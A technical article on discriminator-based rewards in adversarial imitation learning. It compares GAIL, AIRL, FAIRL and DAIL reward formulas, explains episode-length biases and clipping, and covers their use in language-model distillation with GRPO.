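# Discriminator-based rewards in adversarial imitation learning

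## How a classifier can supply the reward for imitation

Imitation learning trains a computer system to perform a skill using recordings of a human or machine expert. One family of methods, adversarial imitation learning, trains two models together: a learner and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner receives a reward that increases with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a piece of the learner's behaviour came from the expert. Nobody has to write a formula for good performance, which is useful for tasks like driving. As Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, people can show the right behaviour in such tasks far more easily than they can specify it.

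Ho and Ermon introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), and it is usually called GAIL, after the title's initials. A recent survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), still treats GAIL as the seminal work behind today's adversarial methods. Most of the research concerns the control of simulated robots, but since late 2025 researchers have also applied the method to language models. Chi, Wu and colleagues used it to train small models on the answers of GPT-5-Chat in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta refined that version in September 2026 in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*.

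### Demonstrations and compounding errors

At each step, the learner's sensors report a state s, such as the joint angles and speeds of a walking robot. The learner then takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques, which leads to a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner never sees the expert's policy directly, only demonstrations that record the states the expert met and the actions the expert took there. The expert may be a person, a trained controller or a stronger model.

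The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to that action. Cloning needs no reward or trial runs, but it only teaches the policy what to do in states the expert visited. Once the policy runs on its own, its actions determine which states it reaches. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several possible causes of a first mistake, including too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and a network too small to reproduce the expert's decisions. That mistake takes the policy to a state that the demonstrations cover thinly or not at all, which makes a second mistake more likely.

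Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert. If the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε, and on some problems the loss does grow with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for this quadratic growth. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lost only one step. Doubling T to 200 raises the expected loss to about 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

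This is a worst case, and more recent theory gives both lower and higher estimates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s), which is the usual choice for text. It assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. For a deterministic expert whose rule stays the same over time, it proves that the error grows only linearly with T, and that it does not grow at all if the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range. For continuous actions such as torques, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert can have an error that grows exponentially with T, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, such as those that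 commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this. Compounding error therefore seems to be a stronger argument against plain cloning in robotics than in text.

The result of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, so another way to avoid it is to give the learner more information. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm that runs the policy and has the expert give the correct action in each state the policy reaches. The expert must therefore be available throughout training. Ho and Ermon instead assumed that the learner can practise in the environment without limit, but cannot query the expert and receives no reward from the environment.

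### The occupancy measure

Practice is only useful if something scores it. Ho and Ermon score it by comparing the situations and actions that the policy produces with those in the demonstrations. The quantity they compare is the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

The sum counts how often the policy π visits state s, with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that gives later visits less weight. Multiplying by π(a|s) divides those visits among the possible actions. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values sum to one, so the occupancy measure is in effect the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits. The expert's occupancy measure is ρ_E.

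A policy and its occupancy measure determine each other. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers π(a|s). A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure, ρ_E, therefore acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits, and visits those states as often as the expert does. Behaviour cloning's objective has no term for how often the learner visits each state.

Exact matching would be a mistake in practice, though. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs in a large environment with a count of zero, and to match it exactly, the policy would have to avoid all of those pairs just because data is lacking. The learner needs a less strict measure of the distance between two distributions, one that it can estimate from samples, and a classifier can provide it.

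### The training loop

GAIL starts with the demonstrations, a policy network and a discriminator network. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator on expert pairs, which carry the label 1, and policy pairs, which carry the label 0. Its output D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. The loss is the cross-entropy: −log D for an expert pair and −log(1 − D) for a policy pair. A wrong answer close to certainty therefore costs far more than a wrong answer near 0.5.
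3. Convert D into a reward for each of the policy's pairs. GAIL uses r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)), which climbs from zero without limit as D goes from 0 to 1.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable if they led to a high total reward.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

In the original paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and the policy minimizes the cost log D. The reward in step 3 is the same quantity, written in the convention that, according to Santana, most current software follows. Orsini and colleagues compared four possible formulas for the reward.

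Step 4 credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that come after it. The policy can therefore learn to recover, because an action that leads back to states the expert frequents is credited with the rewards available there. The update also has to be small, because the estimate of the right direction is noisy. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

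Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) was tested on nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a three-dimensional humanoid. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every size of demonstration set tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the experts using the true reward.

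### What the discriminator's output measures

Why a classifier's output should work as a reward becomes clear from the ideal case, in which the discriminator minimizes its loss exactly. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, solved this case for image generators, and the same argument applies here. Take a single pair (s,a), and suppose that expert and policy each supply half of the training samples. The pair turns up at rate ρ_E among the expert's samples and at rate ρ_π among the policy's, so its share of the loss is proportional to

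−ρ_E log D − ρ_π log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is zero where ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D). Solving for D gives

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

and this is a minimum, since the second derivative is positive. Dividing D* by 1 − D* removes the common denominator and leaves ρ_E/ρ_π. This is the density ratio, which tells how much more often the expert produces the pair than the policy does. Its logarithm is the discriminator's logit:

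log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

If the two sources supply unequal numbers of samples, the logit shifts by the same constant for every pair, so the ranking of pairs does not change.

When the two distributions coincide, D* is 1/2 everywhere, so every pair receives the same reward. Goodfellow and colleagues also substituted D* into the objective and obtained, apart from constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. GAIL's policy updates are meant to reduce this divergence.

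The density ratio is the ratio of the time that the expert and the policy spend in state s, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to action a in that state. When the policy strays from the states the expert visits, the first factor pulls it back.

To leave out the first factor, suppose there is only one state, with two actions A and B, and the expert chooses A 80% of the time. The table shows the ideal discriminator's output for four policies.

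| Policy's probability of A | D*(A) | D*(B) | Logit of A | Logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.12 | +0.69 |

In the first two rows, the policy chooses A too rarely, and A earns the higher reward. At 0.8, the policy matches the expert, and both actions earn the same reward. In the last row, the policy chooses A too often, and B earns more, even though the expert still chooses A four times as often as B. The reward therefore shows which actions the policy takes less often than the expert does, not how good those actions are, and it is valid only for the policy that supplied the samples. If training stopped updating the discriminator at the first row, A would keep earning more, and the policy would eventually choose A every time. This is why the loop retrains the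 discriminator before each policy update.

All of this holds for an ideal discriminator. A real one estimates the ratio from a limited number of samples, and it can saturate, meaning that it gives every sample a probability close to 0 or 1.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The same scheme applies to text. The state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the policy is the language model being trained. The expert is typically a stronger model, in which case the process is called distillation. Often the expert's owner provides the text of its responses but not their probabilities, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the practical reality when distilling from GPT-5 or Claude. A discriminator works well in this setting because it needs only samples.

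Chi and colleagues changed the classification task. Their discriminator reads one response at a time and gives it a score r(x,y), which can be any real number. Training then compares the scores of two responses to the same prompt, y_E from the expert and y_π from the policy. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between the scores into a probability that y_E is the expert's. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

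−log σ(r(x,y_E) − r(x,y_π)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls as the expert's response scores further above the policy's. The score of the policy's response then serves directly as its reward.

The ideal score is again a log density ratio. Suppose two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, are shown in unknown order, one from the expert, with probabilities p_E, and one from the policy π. The odds that y is the expert's are p_E(y)π(y′) to p_E(y′)π(y), and the logarithm of these odds is the log density ratio of y minus that of y′. Ma and colleagues prove that, in general, the best possible score is log(p_E(y|x)/π(y|x)) + c(x), where c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Their example has the same probabilities as the first row of the table, and the two scores differ by log 16, or about 2.77, as do the two logits there.

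The term c(x) is arbitrary because the loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily closer to the expert than a response that scores 1 on another.

Some evidence suggests that the paired loss works better than ordinary cross-entropy for text. Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each loss and had GPT-4o grade the results. On their main test set, the average grade was 48.9 with the paired loss and 47.9 with cross-entropy. On three other sets, the averages were 47.9 and 46.4. Because this is a single comparison on one small model, it supports using the paired loss as a reasonable default but doesn't settle which loss is better.

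### From scores to policy updates

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use the advantage instead of the raw reward. The advantage is how much better a sample scored than the policy's average in the same situation. An update makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The average is unknown, so in control tasks a separate network usually estimates it.

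Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024, does without that network. It draws a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy, eight of them in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, and standardizes their rewards within the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token (word or piece of a word) in response i then receives the same advantage A_i. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure as comparing several answers to a single question.

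Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, so the arbitrary constant c(x), which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

Dividing all four scores by 1,000 also changes nothing, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. A group whose scores differ by thousandths therefore affects the policy as strongly as one whose scores differ by whole points. Only the order and relative spacing of the scores matter, so if a discriminator ranks nearly equal responses by chance, that ranking still affects the policy at full strength.

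## Choosing the formula that turns discriminator output into reward

The formula −log(1 − D), which Ho and Ermon used in GAIL, is one of several that turn the discriminator's output D into a reward. Most of the alternatives rank samples in the same order but differ in the sign of the rewards and the spacing between them, and either difference can determine whether training works.

The formulas are easiest to compare as functions of the logit x = log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π) for an ideal discriminator. At x = 0, the expert and the policy produce a sample equally often, and at x = −2, the policy produces it about 7.4 times as often as the expert.

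### Five formulas and the divergences behind them

In terms of x, GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^x), the softplus function, which is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The reward log D equals −softplus(−x). AIRL, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), uses the logit x itself. FAIRL, from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), uses −x·e^x. The newest formula, DAIL, comes from an automated search described in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

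| Name | Reward as a function of x | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | softplus(x) | Jensen-Shannon |
| log D | −softplus(−x) | one without a common name |
| AIRL, the logit | x | reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) |
| FAIRL | −x·e^x | forward KL |
| DAIL | 0.5·sigmoid(x)·[tanh(x) + 1] | no named one |

Names are not a safe guide to the formula in a given program. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for instance, give log D as GAIL's reward.

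Differentiating a divergence gives a reward that reduces it. Let u = ρ_π/ρ_E, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the expert's samples. If the policy produces one pair slightly more often, the divergence changes at the rate f′(u), so a reward of −f′(u) steers the policy towards a lower divergence. For the reverse KL divergence, f(u) = u log u and −f′(u) is x − 1. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, −f′(u) is softplus(x) − log 2. Chirra and colleagues derive both and then drop the constants, as implementations do. The constants make no difference when all episodes have the same length, but they matter a great deal when lengths vary because they change the sign of many rewards.

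DAIL's formula corresponds to a valid f-divergence, although Chirra and colleagues write that it does not. By the derivative rule, any reward that increases with x corresponds to a convex f. For DAIL, f′(u) = −1/[(1 + u)(1 + u²)], which increases with u. The formula therefore has the same justification as GAIL's for an ideal discriminator, though nobody chose it for that reason.

The choice of divergence matters most when the policy can't match the expert exactly. Reverse KL is large when the policy does things the expert rarely does, and forward KL is large when the policy omits things the expert does. Suppose some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A policy that tries to cover both routes with a single broad distribution may steer into the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) argues that imitating one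 route is often enough, and that reverse KL is the right choice for this. It also finds that GAIL and behaviour cloning often interpolate between such alternatives.

Fu and colleagues used the logit for a different reason. They wanted to recover a reward that would still be useful in a changed environment, so they gave the discriminator the form D = e^f/(e^f + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function. The logit is then f − log π(a|s), which is a reward f plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. They trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. On the altered robot, a new policy trained on the part of f that depends only on the state scored 130, GAIL's old policy scored −59, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. This benefit comes from the structure of the discriminator, not from the logit formula alone. On benchmarks without such changes, AIRL and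 GAIL differed negligibly.

### Poor, middling and expert-like samples

The next table gives each reward at five logits, with its slope in brackets. A steeper slope means a larger difference in reward between two samples with similar logits.

| x | D | GAIL | log D | AIRL | FAIRL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 (0.02) | −4.02 (0.98) | −4 (1) | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.000006 (0.00002) |
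| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 (0.12) | −2.13 (0.88) | −2 (1) | 0.27 (0.14) | 0.002 (0.006) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 (0.50) | −0.69 (0.50) | 0 (1) | 0 (−1) | 0.25 (0.38) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 (0.88) | −0.13 (0.12) | 2 (1) | −14.8 (−22.2) | 0.86 (0.13) |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 (0.98) | −0.02 (0.02) | 4 (1) | −218 (−273) | 0.98 (0.02) |

Early in training, or whenever the discriminator is very accurate, most of the policy's samples lie near the top of the table. GAIL's reward is almost flat there, and DAIL's is even flatter, so a bad sample and a slightly less bad one receive nearly the same reward. The log D reward and AIRL's logit reward keep almost their full slope, which gives the policy a clearer direction for improvement if the discriminator ranks poor samples reliably. For expert-like samples, the GAIL and AIRL rewards keep rising, while log D and DAIL level off and give good and very good samples nearly the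 same reward.

Standardizing the rewards, as GRPO does within a group of responses, restores their overall size but not their spacing. For four responses with logits −6, −5, −4 and −3, using the logit as the reward gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. GAIL's formula gives −0.92, −0.68, −0.05 and +1.64, so only the best response becomes more probable.

Unlike the other rewards, FAIRL's peaks at x = −1, where the policy produces a sample about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and then falls steeply. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. Their derivation shows that the expected reward equals minus the forward KL divergence, up to a constant factor. But a policy update holds the reward for each sample fixed, and the formula can then move the policy away from the expert. In the earlier example with actions A and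 B, the expert chooses A 80% of the time. If the policy chooses A half the time, FAIRL gives A a reward of −0.75 and B a reward of +0.37. The update makes B more probable, although the policy already chooses it too often. The derivative rule would instead give forward KL the reward e^x, which favours A.

Even so, Ghasemipour and colleagues report good results with FAIRL on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations, it scored 6,607 on the Ant task, compared with 6,024 for AIRL and 82 for behaviour cloning. One possible explanation is that the policy's logits mostly stayed below −1, where FAIRL's reward still rises with x. The comparison is also weak evidence about which formula is better, since Ghasemipour and colleagues note that either FAIRL or AIRL can beat the other with enough tuning. When Chirra and colleagues tested all the formulas with the same settings, FAIRL performed poorly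 on both groups of tasks.

### How the sign of the reward changes episode length

Many tasks end early when the robot falls or reaches its goal, which is equivalent to giving a reward of zero for every remaining step. The agent can therefore increase its total reward by prolonging the episode if all rewards are positive, or by ending it sooner if all are negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this bias can outweigh what the discriminator has learned about the expert.

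Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A policy that wastes time goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Half of the expert's steps are "1 to 2", and so are half of the policy's, so D = 1/2 for that step. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so D = 2/3. The expert never takes the step back, so there D = 0. GAIL's formula turns these values into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

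- expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- route with the loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop earns a higher return even though the discriminator is ideal and gives no reward for the step back. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) generalize this point in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. Alternating forever between expert and non-expert actions then gives a higher return than finishing the task whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any discount factor above about 0.618. Most discount factors used in practice are close to 1, so they meet this condition.

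Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose the discriminator gives an untrained walking policy a logit of −1 at every step, so the reward log D is about −1.31. Ignoring discounting, the return is about −13 if the policy falls after 10 steps and about −131 if it stays up for 100. The policy can therefore raise its return by falling sooner.

Jena and colleagues recommend the logit as a "neutral" reward because it can be positive or negative. If expert actions earn a fixed amount and all others lose the same amount, neither looping nor stopping early gives a higher return than the expert's route. This argument assumes the discriminator gives expert actions a positive reward from the start. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that, in practice, the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained policy's samples, so early logits are mostly negative and the policy tends to end its episodes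 early.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six tasks, using five expert demonstrations each. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends early if the robot gets into a bad position, policies trained with GAIL's formula reached normalized returns between 1.01 and 1.10, while those trained with the logit or log D stayed at about zero. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes don't end early, all eight formulas did about equally well.

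A positive reward was not enough, however. Wang and Li also tried e^D, which ranges from 1 to about 2.7, but it failed on Ant and reached only 0.24 on Walker2d. They suspect the formula rewards obviously poor samples too much. GAIL's reward for such samples is almost zero.

The reward's sign can even produce apparent success without any imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, which gave the policy the same reward at every step. On Hopper, the policy learned only to stay upright, yet it reached about a third of the expert's return without using any demonstrations.

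In language models, this bias disappears if each response receives a single reward and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. It can return as a preference for long or short responses if each token receives its own reward and training sums them.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

The algorithm in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, known as DAC, removes the assumption that everything after the end is worth zero. (It also reuses samples from earlier policies, to reduce the amount of practice.) DAC adds an absorbing state s_a after each final state. Once there, the policy stays there whatever it does. An extra input marks this state with a 1, and all its other inputs are zero. The expert's recordings get the same addition, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to end its episodes. The return from the last real step T becomes

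R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_a)/(1 − γ),

where r(s_a) is the learned reward of the absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times r(s_a). Kostrikov and colleagues found it much more stable to let the value network learn this quantity during training than to insert the closed formula.

In the looping example, suppose the discriminator gives the absorbing state D = 0.5, which GAIL's formula turns into a reward of 0.69 per step. If the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route now totals 69.7 and the loop totals 69.0. The policy no longer loses reward by finishing early, because it keeps earning rewards after it reaches the goal.

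Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to finish its task quickly. Without the correction, GAIL's formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, whereas DAC soon learned to imitate them. The correction also helped with AIRL's reward, which otherwise led the agent to end episodes early.

DAC's weakness is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds where an episode could end in success or failure. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. DAC learned poor policies in such cases, as did GAIL with log D. The discriminator can still recognize a wrong door in the last real step, but the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times and can outweigh the reward for that step. Jena and colleagues got better results with the logit and no absorbing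 state, although they used only three random seeds.

Fixing the length of every episode is simpler where the task permits it. Chirra and colleagues ran every episode for exactly 1,000 steps, and AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on their simulated robots. Wang and Li tested the same five robots, among others, with variable episode lengths, and the logit failed on three of those five. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that early endings caused much of the failure Wang and Li observed.

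### DAIL, a formula found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues tested whether a search guided by results could find a better formula than the ones people had derived from divergences. They started with the four older formulas in the first table, written as short programs. In each of 10 rounds, they drew 20 random pairs of formulas. For each pair, they gave GPT-4.1-mini both formulas' code and scores, and the language model wrote a new formula that combined or modified the two. The researchers used each of the 200 candidates to train a policy on a simplified version of Space Invaders, then scored the candidate by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. This is the least average distance that samples of one distribution must move to become the other. The ten best formulas went into the next round. The search took three hours.

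The best formula found was 0.5·sigmoid(x)·[tanh(x) + 1]. Compared with GAIL, the best of the starting formulas, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalized return by 12.5%. A second search on the same game produced formulas with very similar shapes. The five best formulas from a search on another game, Breakout, included the first search's best formula multiplied by two.

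DAIL's formula also worked on tasks outside the search. Chirra and colleagues compared it with the older formulas on two other simple games and five simulated robots, using identical settings and 16 random seeds. On the games, DAIL was clearly ahead on every summary measure. On the robots, it had the best mean, but AIRL had a slightly higher median and did better on Reacher, an arm-reaching task. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with A2C, a reinforcement learning algorithm not used in the search. Rewards from less common divergences beat DAIL on two of seven tasks. The squared Hellinger divergence scored 0.94 on Reacher, compared with 0.63 for DAIL, and was slightly ahead on Walker2d.

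To explain the result, Chirra and colleagues recorded the log density ratios of the policy's samples during training. Many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour. DAIL gives that tail almost no reward and still has a useful slope between −1 and 0. At a log ratio of −1.8, DAIL's reward is 1.5% of its value at 0, compared with 22% for GAIL, so GAIL still noticeably rewards nearly random behaviour.

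They also trained policies with each factor of the formula alone. At x = −1.8, the tanh factor gives 5% of its value at zero, and the sigmoid gives 28%. The full formula performed best, followed by the tanh factor and then the sigmoid, as the explanation predicts. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with DAIL became less random than those trained with GAIL and resembled policies trained on the true reward. This is weaker evidence, because a policy can also become less random while learning the wrong behaviour.

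The advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularized, meaning how its training discourages extreme or abrupt outputs. The table shows average normalized returns over the three games.

| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay (keeps network weights small) | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus (favours less certain outputs) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization (limits each layer's amplification) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
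| Gradient penalty (discourages abrupt changes in output) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL leads in three of the five cases, and its largest lead comes from GAIL's collapse under spectral normalization. The search used a gradient penalty, so the formula may be partly adapted to the range of logits the penalty produces. If so, it would be less suitable with a regularizer that moves the logits out of that range. It would be even less suitable with a saturated discriminator, because DAIL's slope is only 0.00002 at x = −4.

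DAIL's reward is never negative, so it also keeps the bias towards long episodes. In the looping example, it gives the loop a return of 1.01 and the expert's route 0.78. The tests were unlikely to reveal this bias, because the robot episodes had a fixed length and staying alive is an advantage in the games.

### Limiting very large rewards

As D approaches 1, both GAIL's reward and the logit grow without limit. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) links this to failures with deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state. If that action differs from the expert's, the policy almost never produces the expert's state-action pair, so the density ratio there is enormous. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's gradient can then grow without bound as the policy becomes deterministic. In their experiments,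 with 11 runs per setting, training with deterministic policies failed more than 36% of the time on average. Policies that kept some randomness always converged, but took about ten times as long.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the logit is safer than GAIL's formula because it exceeds any given threshold over a smaller range of D. The proof is correct, but the ranges are too similar to explain a practical difference in stability. At their threshold of 5, GAIL's reward exceeds the threshold when D is above 0.99326, and the logit does when D is above 0.99331.

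Their remedy is CREDO, short for "Clipping REward of Discriminator Outlier". The published algorithm removes every expert sample whose reward is 5 or more from the discriminator's training data, then calculates the policy's rewards as usual. The discriminator therefore stops training on expert samples that it already recognizes with near certainty. The algorithm doesn't cap the reward, although the name and the main text suggest that it does. With CREDO, far fewer runs failed, and training still needed only about a tenth of the data that a GAIL version with a random policy required. If the experiments followed the published algorithm, these results support filtering the expert data and don't show what a cap would do.

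Explicit caps on the reward are also common. Jena and colleagues describe the usual cap for GAIL's formula, which replaces 1 − D with a small constant ε whenever 1 − D falls below ε, so the reward never exceeds log(1/ε). For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits each token's reward to between −β and β. It also uses stored samples and updates the discriminator several times per policy update.

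Capping the logit at 5 should do little harm. A logit of 5 means that the expert produces the sample about 148 times as often as the policy does. The density ratio averages at most 1 over the policy's own samples, so an ideal discriminator would assign a logit of 5 or more to at most one in 148 of them. If larger logits are common among the policy's samples, many of them are wrong, and the cap limits how much these errors distort the reward.

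Cutting off low rewards is riskier. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this in a related setting, where a discriminator tries to identify a hidden label from the policy's behaviour. If the discriminator assigns the correct label a probability below its prior, the method treats the result as noise and sets the reward to zero. In imitation, the equivalent rule would set the reward to zero whenever D < 0.5. Most samples from an untrained policy fall in that range, so the policy would have almost nothing to learn from.

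### Which formula suits which task

The choice of formula should start with episode length. If every episode has the same length, or a whole response receives a single reward, the logit is a sensible default. It separates poor samples as clearly as good ones, and the scores that Chi and colleagues use for language models already have this form. Limiting the logit at both ends protects against extreme values, but a lower limit close to the policy's typical logits would remove the logit's main advantage, its separation of poor samples.

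If episodes vary in length and staying alive is part of the skill, GAIL's formula has the strongest record of the older formulas. For tasks that the policy should finish quickly, log D can work when success is the only possible ending, though its bias may explain some of its good results. When both early failure and needless delay are possible, the logit with DAC's absorbing state is the more careful choice, unless good and bad endings need different rewards. In that case, the results of Jena and colleagues favour the logit without the absorbing state.

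DAIL's formula is worth comparing with GAIL's when most of the policy's logits lie between about −2 and 1, with the same regularizer for both. Chirra and colleagues note that DAIL's formula stays fixed throughout training, so the logits can move out of the range where it is useful as the discriminator becomes more certain. FAIRL has the weakest case because its good results depended on tuning and its reward can favour actions that the policy already takes too often.

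## Checking whether the reward is informative

A reward computed from the discriminator's logits can only distinguish samples whose logits differ. The policy update compares the policy's own samples with one another, so the differences among those samples are the ones that matter. The reward is informative if it ranks them reliably and in an order that leads the policy towards the expert's behaviour.

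Discriminator accuracy, the share of samples that the discriminator assigns to the correct source, doesn't measure whether the reward is informative. Suppose a discriminator gives every expert sample a logit of +8 and every policy sample a logit of −8. Its accuracy is 100%, but all the policy's samples earn the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar outcome. The discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, but the robot-arm policy trained on its reward succeeded in about 25% of trials, no better than before training.

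### Separating the sources and ranking the samples

Accuracy measures how well the discriminator separates policy samples from expert samples, but the policy update depends on how well the discriminator ranks policy samples against each other. The table lists three ways this ranking can fail, then a harmless case that looks like a failure.

| Situation | Scores of the policy's samples | Accuracy on new samples |
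|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | Nearly equal | Often close to 100% |
| Order set by noise | Unequal, but a second discriminator would rank them differently | Any value |
| Order set by something irrelevant | Unequal and stable, but unrelated to good behaviour | Any value |
| Policy matches expert | Nearly equal, with D close to 0.5 | About 50% |

The discriminator's output D can be close to 0.5 because the policy matches the expert, which is the goal of training, or because the discriminator is too small or has trained too little to find the difference. Training a new, larger discriminator on the same samples helps tell these cases apart. If it can separate the two sources, the policy has not yet matched the expert.

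A nearly flat reward can slow training even when it ranks outputs perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that learn from people's preferences between responses. It proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the policy's samples. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound rises tenfold, however accurate the ranking.

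They also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the "true" reward. One of their training rewards ranked every pair of responses correctly but compressed the differences between them. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. Across the rewards they tested, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own samples. The second correlation is negative in large part because of the compressed reward, which they built to have high accuracy and low variance.

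High reward variance is not enough either. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with that model produced the largest increase in its own scores, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

These experiments put all the reward models on the same scale. GRPO rescales each group separately, so a group with nearly equal scores no longer slows training, but small errors in those scores can determine the update.

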